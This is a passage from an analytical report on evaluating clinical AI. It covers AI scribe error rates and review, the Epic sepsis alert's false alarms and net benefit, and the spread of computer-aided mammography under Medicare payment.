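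The evidence on time is weaker. The same review estimates that documentation time fell by 0.24 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a fall of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Ekstrom cites another analysis, which pooled 14 studies and found a larger fall in documentation workload (0.71 standard deviations), though the studies were generally of low quality. Many of these studies measure time with computer logs, so they at least avoid the problems of self-reported savings.

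A large total can also mean little time saved per doctor. Kaiser Permanente's physicians reportedly saved nearly 16,000 hours, or just over two hours each over the whole study period. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care, documentation took up 36.3% of an appointment without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But the doctors then had to review and edit the drafts, and appointments were not significantly shorter overall.

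### How often drafts are wrong

A low error rate per sentence can still leave errors in many notes. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 450 AI-written notes with transcripts of simulated primary care consultations. The researchers, who worked at the scribe company Tortus, called an error major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

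| | Inventions | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Average per 10 notes | 4 | 38 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average major errors per 10 notes | 2 | 6 |

Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that notes doctors write themselves contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions. The AI's notes look no worse by comparison, although the studies counted errors differently.

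The totals combine 18 experiments with different instructions and software, some of which worked much better than others. In one experiment, the researchers had the model extract facts from the transcript before writing the note. It made 25 major inventions in 25 notes, compared with 4 in an experiment without that step. Rewriting the instructions for the simpler version reduced the number from 4 to 1. An update to a scribe could change its error rate considerably, so a hospital needs to repeat its tests after each one.

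Error counts also depend on how researchers look for errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (*One note in three*, 2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, producing 565 notes. Twelve searches through the notes found 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed a test of importance. Two AI models then tried to refute each of these, leaving 618, or about one error per note. Without the refutation step, the researchers would have reported about ten per note.

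The mix of errors varies just as much. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. They calculate that differences in method alone could produce such a gap. A hospital therefore cannot choose between two vendors by comparing error rates from separate studies. It needs to run both scribes on the same recordings and have the same people check the notes.

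### How a severity grade changes the ranking

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to grade errors in AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5, according to the harm each could do if nobody corrected it. Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. An irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer got a 1. Reporting an electrocardiogram as an echocardiogram, a different heart test, got a 2, and an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain got a 4. A false statement that the patient should continue their current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, got a 5.

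Omissions were more common than inventions, but inventions tended to be more serious. Which type looks worse depends on how one counts:

| Measure | Omissions | Inventions | Larger problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with this type of error | 64 | 41 | Omissions |
| Errors graded 3 or higher | 19 | 23 | Inventions |
| Errors graded 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 | Inventions |
| Sum of the grades | 129 | 109 | Omissions |
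| Sum if each grade is three times as bad as the one below | 538 | 569 | Inventions |

The difference between 7 and 9 could easily be chance. There is better evidence that inventions are typically worse than omissions, since doctors graded the severity of 56% of inventions at 3 or higher, compared with only 30% of omissions.

The last two rows show that grades alone do not determine the ranking. Adding the grades treats an error graded 5 as exactly five times as bad as one graded 1, but a wrong instruction about a diabetes drug seems more than five times as bad as an irrelevant remark about computers. A hospital has to decide how many minor errors it would accept to avoid one serious error, and that decision can change which type of error it tries to fix first.

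Taylor and colleagues' overall quality score has the same weakness. Each draft starts with one point for each of four error types and loses 0.2 points per grade of severity. A draft with one potentially dangerous made-up statement and no other errors would score 3 out of 4. The median draft scored 4, but 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error graded 4 or 5. The confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, which would mean roughly 260 to 620 such drafts in the whole pilot.

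Each doctor graded their own drafts alone, so another doctor might have graded the same errors differently. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers can agree on such grades. They adapted a method from engineering in which reviewers grade how often each kind of failure occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect. Reviewers applied it to 36 AI-written hospital discharge summaries and, by the second round, agreed well on severity and detectability.

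Those three grades correspond to the three quantities in the formula for expected harm. But a detectability grade is only a reviewer's opinion of how easily a doctor would notice an error. Measuring how many errors doctors miss requires checking the notes they have signed.

### What the doctor's review catches

Some errors are easy to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe transcribed "pantoprazole", a stomach medicine, as the Dutch for "plant care". But the same scribe once drafted the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiologist's note, after the patient had talked about their cancer treatment. A tired doctor could overlook that line because it looks like an ordinary part of a note. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that AI errors may generally be harder to spot in a routine review than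 doctors' own errors.

Omissions may be even harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. Suppose the doctors at Davis missed 20% of the serious inventions and 40% of the serious omissions. On average, 1.8 of the 9 inventions graded 4 or 5 would then reach the patient's record, compared with 2.8 of the 7 omissions, so omissions would again be the larger problem.

Doctors also differ greatly in how much they edit. At Davis, the average share of words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 scribe users said they corrected nearly all the documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less.

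The doctors at Davis signed 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) without changing a word. If those drafts contained serious errors as often as the graded ones, doctors would have signed about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes unedited with a serious error in them. The true number could be lower, because doctors may leave a draft alone when they have read it and found it correct, or higher, because doctors who edit a draft can still miss a serious error.

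Two thirds of the graded drafts had no faults, yet doctors changed about 85% of drafts, so many edits must have been for style or preference. The amount of editing is therefore a poor measure of how well doctors catch errors. Taylor and colleagues graded the drafts but did not check the signed notes for remaining errors, so we cannot tell from their figures how many errors doctors missed.

A randomised trial in Israel came closer by scoring documents before and after review. Gorenshtein, Weisblat and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, studied reports on nerve and muscle tests for 200 patients. For half of the patients, an AI system drafted the report and a physician revised it. For the rest, a physician wrote it alone. Specialists who did not know how each report had been produced scored it from 0 to 1 for its findings and diagnosis:

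| Report | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| AI draft | 0.70 |
| AI draft after a physician's revision | 0.94 |
| Physician alone | 0.94 |

In this study, the review brought poor drafts up to the standard of unaided physicians. But only three physicians took part, and they could compare each draft with the test data. A doctor checking a scribe's draft often has only their memory of the conversation, and at Davis the median gap between the visit and the grading of the draft was almost four hours. The AI also did not improve the average quality of the reports, so its main possible benefit was saving time, but the physicians rated it only 1.7 out of 5 for reducing their workload.

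A hospital could measure how many errors its doctors miss by keeping recordings of a random sample of visits, with patients' consent, and having a second clinician compare them with the signed notes. It should do the same for notes that doctors wrote without AI, because those contain errors too.

### How Ontario weighed accuracy

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors to sell AI scribes to health providers. It scored bidders out of 530 points. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the accuracy of the notes was worth 20 points (4%), and a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%).

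Vendors needed 371 points in total to qualify, with no minimum score for accuracy. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could have lost another 139 points and still qualified, while one with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks for everything else.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved systems made mistakes:

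| Problem | Systems affected |
| --- | --- |
| Invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed it | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |

These figures are percentages of systems, so they do not mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. Two recordings per vendor are too few to estimate any one system's error rate. The vendors also produced the notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

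Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the errors came from 2024-era scribes and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Newer scribes are probably better, but the Auditor General's criticism of the scoring does not depend on that. Supply Ontario's evaluators had noted the errors, and its rules gave those errors almost no influence on which vendors it approved. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports the view that rapid change is a reason to evaluate scribes regularly, since their accuracy can change over time.

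The province also relied on doctors to review the notes. The minister responsible said that practitioners will always do so before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The Auditor General recommended making this confirmation compulsory. That would remind doctors of their duty, but it would not show how carefully they had read a note.

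Supply Ontario agreed to look into compulsory confirmation and to set minimum scores in future AI purchases. It refused to give accuracy more weight, saying that its mandatory and scored requirements together already gave accuracy enough. The minimum scores are arguably the more important change, because a vendor that falls below one cannot make up the difference with points for a local office. How much they help will depend on how high Supply Ontario sets them and whether they cover accuracy, since its reply mentioned only security and privacy as their purpose.

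Doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026) that the invented facts had received too much attention and that the most significant finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unverified claims.

### What satisfaction surveys miss

Stanford Health Care tried a tool that drafts explanations of test results for patients. *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations* (Shah, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey answered by only 93 of the 244 clinicians who had used the tool. Of those 93, 72% said it led to better explanations and 54% thought it was ready for broad use.

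The true share could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the 151 non-respondents thought the explanations were better, to 89%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who tried the tool once and gave up may have been less inclined to answer. Stanford could reduce the uncertainty by comparing how often respondents and non-respondents used the tool, and by following up with a random sample of the non-respondents.

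Even the clinicians who answered were less positive about accuracy. Of 16 written comments about it, 13 were negative, and one clinician wrote that the tool left out some laboratory results or explained them wrongly. So some respondents were finding mistakes in a tool that they liked overall as a group. The comments don't show how common such errors were, because people often write comments when they have a complaint.

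The Israeli trial also shows that a survey can be wrong about quality even when everyone answers it. Its physicians rated the AI 4 out of 5 for improving their reports, but the specialists gave assisted and unassisted reports the same average score. Gorenshtein and colleagues also found no link between physicians' satisfaction with the AI and how much its drafts needed revising. With only three physicians, the trial could easily have missed a link, so the gap between their opinion and the specialists' scores is the stronger evidence.

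### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Unell and colleagues, whose hospital chatbot data appeared earlier, defend acceptance as a target because a correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked, and because clicks cost less to collect than expert marking. They add that an average score on a test set doesn't show whether the next answer will be a problem, whereas predicting that a user will reject it lets the hospital add a warning, run further checks or withhold the answer.

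Their model predicts rejection moderately well. Given one rejected answer and one accepted answer, it assigns the higher risk to the rejected one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that used only the text of the question scored about 62%. The improvement came from adding the user's department and profession, and which language model had answered.

That improvement is useful for predicting clicks, but it creates a safety problem because the model partly learns which users tend to reject answers. Cardiology's nurse practitioners rarely rejected anything, so the model would tend to rate their questions as low risk. If they accepted answers because they missed errors, the model would give the fewest warnings to the people who most needed them.

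A rejection is useful evidence of an error when the user can check the answer and says what is wrong. One cardiologist called a summary the worst example of false information they had seen. A hospital should immediately compare a complaint like that with the patient's record, whatever the average rating. A sudden rise in rejections within one department is also worth investigating, since it may follow a software update. A rejection without a reason is weaker evidence, because the user may only have wanted a shorter answer.

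A hospital can start by checking the answers that users are predicted to reject, but it also needs to check a random sample of accepted answers, including some from users who never complain.

### Who gains the time and who bears the harm

An AI scribe saves the doctor time, but the patient bears most of the harm from its errors. A doctor who signs a note listing the wrong drug may finish work earlier and never learn of the mistake. Months later, the patient may take the wrong medicine because another doctor trusted the note. The patient usually had no part in choosing the scribe or reviewing the draft.

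Patients also benefit from scribes. The cardiology clinic reported that doctors made more eye contact once they no longer had to type. Ekstrom notes that doctors with burnout report more medical errors, so a scribe that relieves exhaustion might prevent some mistakes while introducing others. Some of the saved time may also go to patients, since a study of five American academic health systems found a slight rise in weekly visits. A survey of doctors cannot show whether these benefits outweigh the harm.

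Doctors have some reason to be careful, because they remain responsible for what they sign. Half of the scribe users in the British survey were slightly concerned about legal risks. But a doctor faces consequences only if somebody traces the harm back to the note, which is difficult when the error is a symptom the scribe left out. For the same reason, the lack of reported patient harm in Ontario is only weak evidence that the scribes are safe.

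Evaluations of AI scribes have mostly measured the effects on doctors. Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use, and five measured both efficiency and clinicians' satisfaction. None of the six systematically compared the content of AI-written notes with that of notes written by people, or checked whether accuracy differed between groups of patients. Such differences are plausible because speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects. Patients who speak that way could have more errors in their notes, even if their doctors save as much time as others do.

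## Hospital sepsis alerts: how many false alarms one true warning is worth

Unlike an AI scribe, a sepsis alert takes up its users' time. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal reaction to an infection. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and mortality rises by about 4% with each hour's delay in treatment (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and no single test is enough to diagnose it, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely. Most of these warnings are false, so a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each true one.

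### How the alert spread before outside tests

The best-known alert is the Epic Sepsis Model. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the electronic record system that 56% of American hospitals and health systems were using by 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems. Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100, based on details such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. They could add it to software they already had, and federal regulation was loose.

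Epic said in its information sheet that the model could tell a patient with sepsis from one without at least 76% of the time. Hospitals had little independent evidence to check this against. One early exception, the two-page *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), had a co-author from Epic. It covered 8,206 stays in five Colorado hospitals and found the model did better than the hospitals' existing warning score (73% against 62% on the same measure).

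Widespread use was therefore weak evidence that the alert worked. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues reviewed AI tools in emergency departments in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026). They found that successful adoption was linked more consistently to integration with the record system, a good fit with staff routines and clinicians' involvement than to the algorithm's performance alone. Epic's model was integrated with the record system from the start.

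### What the 2021 study found

The first large outside test to attract wide attention came from the University of Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

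| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert flagged 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning it scored a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis higher than one without 63% of the time. Random scoring would do so 50% of the time.

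Epic's figure was higher partly because Epic defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the researchers considered this definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning, though they did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this alert. It classified 80% of stays correctly, but 93% of stays did not involve sepsis, so an alert that never sounded would have been correct more often. To judge whether the alert was worth having, a hospital needs to weigh the 843 true warnings against the 6,128 false alarms.

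### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale. It starts from the risk of sepsis at which staff would be indifferent between acting and not acting, called p. Suppose that acting on a patient with sepsis does an amount of good B, and that acting on a patient without it does an amount of harm C, such as wasted time or needless antibiotics. At a risk of exactly p, the expected good and the expected harm are equal:

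p × B = (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives C/B = p/(1 − p), the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of one true warning. If staff would act at a risk of 10%, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, so they are in effect willing to accept nine false alarms to find one case. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* works in the other direction, from harms to a risk threshold. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, doctors should operate when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

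The alert then earns one point for each true positive (TP) and loses p/(1 − p) points for each false positive (FP). Dividing by the number of patients, n, gives the formula in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

In the Michigan data, the alert produced 21.9 true positives and 159.4 false positives per 1,000 stays. At p = 10%, nine false positives offset one true positive, so the false positives offset 159.4/9, or 17.7, true positives and leave a net benefit of 4.2. The alert is then worth as much as one that found 4.2 cases per 1,000 stays and never raised a false alarm.

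A hospital could also do without the alert, by checking nobody or by treating every patient as if an alert had sounded. Checking nobody always scores zero. The other results depend on p:

| Risk at which staff would act (p) | False alarms that one true warning is worth | Net benefit of the alert per 1,000 stays | Net benefit of checking everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
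| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 15% | 5.7 | −6.2 | −98.4 |

At the setting the researchers tested, the alert is better than having no alert or checking every patient only if a hospital will accept between about seven (6,128/843) and about 17 false alarms for each true case. A hospital that will accept fewer is better off without the alert. One that will accept more would do better to check every patient or to set the alert to sound at a lower score.

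Error tolerance is easier to discuss when stated as an exchange rate. Most nurses could say whether they would check eight patients to find one with sepsis, but few could say whether a positive predictive value of 12% is acceptable. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) similarly suggest labeling the axes "benefit" and "preference" on graphs that plot net benefit against p. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that every test of a medical prediction model report a measure of this kind, along with a few other results.

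### What clinicians already knew

Net benefit gives the alert full credit for every true positive, even if a doctor had already started treatment. The Michigan researchers therefore checked which patients received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Their results imply roughly these numbers:

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
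| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | 1,025 | 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | 1,685 | 867 | 2,552 |

Clinicians treated about two thirds of the patients in time, twice the share that the alert found. The alert could have helped mainly with the 183 patients it flagged who did not get timely antibiotics. They were 7% of all patients with sepsis and about 21% of those without timely treatment. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, incorrectly describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed. The correct share is better for the alert, but still poor.

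If only these 183 count as benefits, the number of false alarms per case rises from 7 to 33, and the alert is worthwhile only if staff are willing to act at a risk below 3%. The count of 183 may be too low, since an alert could also have sped up treatment that was already going to be timely. It may also be too high, because for some of the 183, a doctor could have suspected sepsis but been slow to order the drugs, or the pharmacy could have been slow to deliver them.

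Alerts can also come late. In Colorado, the model's score reached the alert level a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood to measure lactate, a test doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model did not run in emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay. But Epic had also trained it on data that marked the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and antibiotics were among the model's inputs. A model trained this way can perform well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

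Researchers at Michigan later tested this using only data from before patients had received any relevant tests or treatment. The model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Net benefit would not have revealed the problem, because a warning after the antibiotics counts the same as one six hours before them.

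### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to respond more slowly to true ones, or stop responding to them, which is called alert fatigue. In the Michigan study, the alert would have flagged about 22 patients a day. Two or three of them would have had sepsis, and about four flagged patients a week would have had sepsis and not received timely antibiotics.

Those figures count each stay once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. If staff re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis that would begin within four hours, Healthcare Innovation reports. Even if the alert sounded only the first time a patient's score passed the threshold, the researchers put the figure at 15.

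The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, although the twentieth of a shift probably does more harm than the first. Suppose staff become so tired of alerts that they ignore half of the true ones, while each false alarm still does as much harm as before. At p = 10%, the net benefit in Michigan would fall from 4.2 per 1,000 stays to −6.7, even though the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value would not change.

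Hospitals often try to limit alert fatigue by muting the alert for some hours after it sounds. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested this on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using a newer version of Epic's model that the hospitals had not adapted to their own patients. There were 6 false alerts for every true one when the researchers counted by patient, and 24 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Muting alerts for eight hours reduced the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because patients who develop sepsis often set off a premature alert, which silences a later, well-timed one.

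A single threshold for the whole hospital doesn't account for how much more an alert disrupts some staff than others. A nurse whose job is to look for deteriorating patients loses a few minutes, while a doctor in the middle of a procedure may lose much more. The hospital could send low scores to the nurse and only high ones to the doctor, and decide separately for each how many false alarms one true warning is worth.

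### Epic's reply and its redesign

Epic made a similar point when it disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards should use a higher one. It added that each health system has to balance missed cases against false alarms for each type of user. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

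Epic was right that the threshold is a choice. Aquino describes a hospital where, according to an Epic report, 16% of alerts would be correct at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. Raising the threshold would cut false alarms from about five per true warning to one. But an alert with a higher threshold also misses more cases, and the Michigan alert was already missing two thirds of them. The AUROC of 0.63 covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have improved it.

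In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different statistical method and which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each version to find 60% of the sepsis cases:

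| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
| False alarms per true warning | 6 to 13 | 3 to 7 |

The redesign roughly halved the number of false alarms per case. At a tolerance of nine false alarms per case, version 2 would produce a net benefit in all four health systems, while version 1 would do net harm in at least one. Epic's own estimate of version 2's AUROC, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to the outside researchers' finding.

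Some of the improvement is smaller than it looks. Version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so an alert that finds 60% of the rest finds only 42% of all cases. The threshold needed to find 60% also ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

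The new version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first relevant test or antibiotic order, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted. But their definition of sepsis required staff to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who could benefit most from an alert.

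Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals, so it could not influence anyone's decisions. At the best-balanced setting, it flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases, with about 8 false alarms for each case caught. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, there were about 14 and 16 false alarms per case, so the ratio also depends on which definition a hospital uses. They found a net benefit only at low values of p. No setting made more than half of the alerts correct, so the model isn't worth using for anyone who thinks a false alarm is as bad as a missed case.

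### Who sets p

Calculating net benefit does not tell a hospital what p should be. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. In practice, a hospital picks the score that triggers the alert and leaves p implicit. The people who choose that score may not be the ones who answer the alerts, and they are unlikely to consult the patients who bear the consequences of a missed case.

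The acceptable number of false alarms per true warning also depends on what staff do after an alert. A second look at a patient's chart takes little effort, so it may be worth doing when the risk of sepsis is only 2%. Antibiotics and large amounts of fluid can cause harm, so the risk of sepsis should be higher before staff give them. Hospitals can have a nurse screen the alerts first. Suppose that 1,000 alerts include 120 true ones, and that the nurse dismisses 70% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of the true ones. The doctor then sees 108 true warnings and 264 false ones, or about 2.4 false alarms per true warning instead of 7.3, although the nurse still has to review all 1,000 alerts.

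A hospital could set p openly by asking nurses, doctors and former patients how many people they would check, or treat, to find one case. If the answers differed widely, it could calculate net benefit for each answer and see whether the disagreement affected the decision. In the 2021 study, the alert flagged just over eight patients for each one who had sepsis, so people who answered 10 or 15 would want it, but someone who answered 5 would not.

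### Whether alerts save lives

None of these calculations measures deaths. According to Dutta and colleagues, only one study has linked Epic's model to better outcomes. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, and found 44% lower odds of death related to sepsis. The alert may have helped, but greater awareness of sepsis can also lower the death rate by adding milder cases to the count. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then also diagnose 50 mild cases, one of whom dies, the rate falls to 14% without any deaths being prevented.

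Deaths may also have been falling already. *Digital innovation in healthcare* studied 718,000 patients in English hospital groups, each with a different approach to sepsis screening. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after screening began. But after the researchers allowed for existing trends, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool.

Another alert, TREWS, has promising but ambiguous results. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals, where mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study didn't randomize how quickly clinicians responded, so the patients whose alerts were confirmed quickly may have had more obvious symptoms or been on better-staffed wards.

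Randomised trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results on the speed of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a trial of 598 emergency patients in which a warning in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). The pharmacist's message may have contributed as much as the prediction. In a Thai hospital, an AI alert cut the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46, perhaps because treatment was already fast. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a third trial, of alerts for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Rates of early treatment were almost identical with and without the alert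 (39.0% and 38.9%).

The strongest evidence on deaths comes from a trial of a much simpler alert, based on a three-item bedside score called qSOFA. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, published in 2025, covered 60,055 patients. Wards switched the alert on at different times in a random order, and until then the software silently recorded when it would have sounded. With the alert on, patients were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (confidence interval 7% to 23%), and staff were more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert.

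A 15% relative reduction in deaths would prevent 30 deaths per 1,000 patients if 20% of them would otherwise die, but only 3 per 1,000 if 2% would. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality* criticises the trial's report for not discussing this difference, and for not saying in its conclusion that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. The alert also had drawbacks that a count of false alarms would miss. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2025), it increased emergency resuscitation calls, new kidney replacement therapy and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. However, fewer patients had drug-resistant bacteria or needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

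This trial makes it plausible that a sepsis alert can save lives even if most of its warnings are false, but it cannot show that Epic's alert does. Organisations that still use version 1 are well placed to test whether version 2 saves more lives. Those with several hospitals could switch them to version 2 in a random order and compare deaths, including those after discharge, and time to antibiotics.

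## Computer-aided mammography: wide adoption first, outcome trials later

A mammogram is a breast X-ray that doctors use to look for cancer in women without symptoms. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on the X-ray for a radiologist to check. Like Epic's sepsis alert, it spread through American medicine before anyone had good evidence from ordinary practice that it helped patients. Insurers paid clinics extra for each use.

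### Approval and payment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such program, ImageChecker, in June 1998. The radiologist read a mammogram in the usual way, then switched on the program's marks and looked again at any marked area they had passed over. According to the FDA's notice (1998), radiologists detected about 80 of every 100 cancers without the program and almost 88 with it. These figures came from the manufacturer's studies, and the notice gave no figures for false alarms.

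In 2001, after the software had been approved, radiologists still used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). But by then Congress had ordered Medicare, the public insurer for people aged 65 and over, to pay extra when clinics used the software. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) set the extra payment at up to $15, on top of the normal limit of $69.23. A clinic that screened 10,000 Medicare patients a year could therefore collect up to $150,000 more by using the software, whether or not it helped find more cancers.

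According to Health Imaging's *AIM*, the payment came about after manufacturers, who considered Medicare coverage critical to early sales, lobbied Congress for it. Members may have worried about seeming to deny women an advance in cancer screening, and in 1995 Congress had closed its own office for assessing such evidence.

AJMC's *Computer-aided mammograms increase Medicare cost burden* reports that use among Medicare patients then rose from 3.5% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 79.7% in 2009. The timing suggests that payment was a major cause, since the software had been approved for three years without it and was still little used. Payment was probably not the only cause, though. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) warned that insurance coverage does not guarantee adoption, and clinics were also moving from film to digital images,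 which made the software easier to add.

Radiologists would also have struggled to notice if the software did not help. They saw the benefit at once when a mark drew their attention to a cancer they had overlooked, but if they and the software both missed a cancer, they might learn of it a year later or never.

### Two studies of ordinary clinics

The first large study of the software in everyday use appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. Joshua Fenton and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. As MDedge reported, they found that the software made radiologists' readings less accurate overall. Seven of the clinics had introduced it during the study, which allowed a comparison of their results before and after:

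| At the seven clinics | Before the software | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mammograms that led to a recall for more tests, per 1,000 | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
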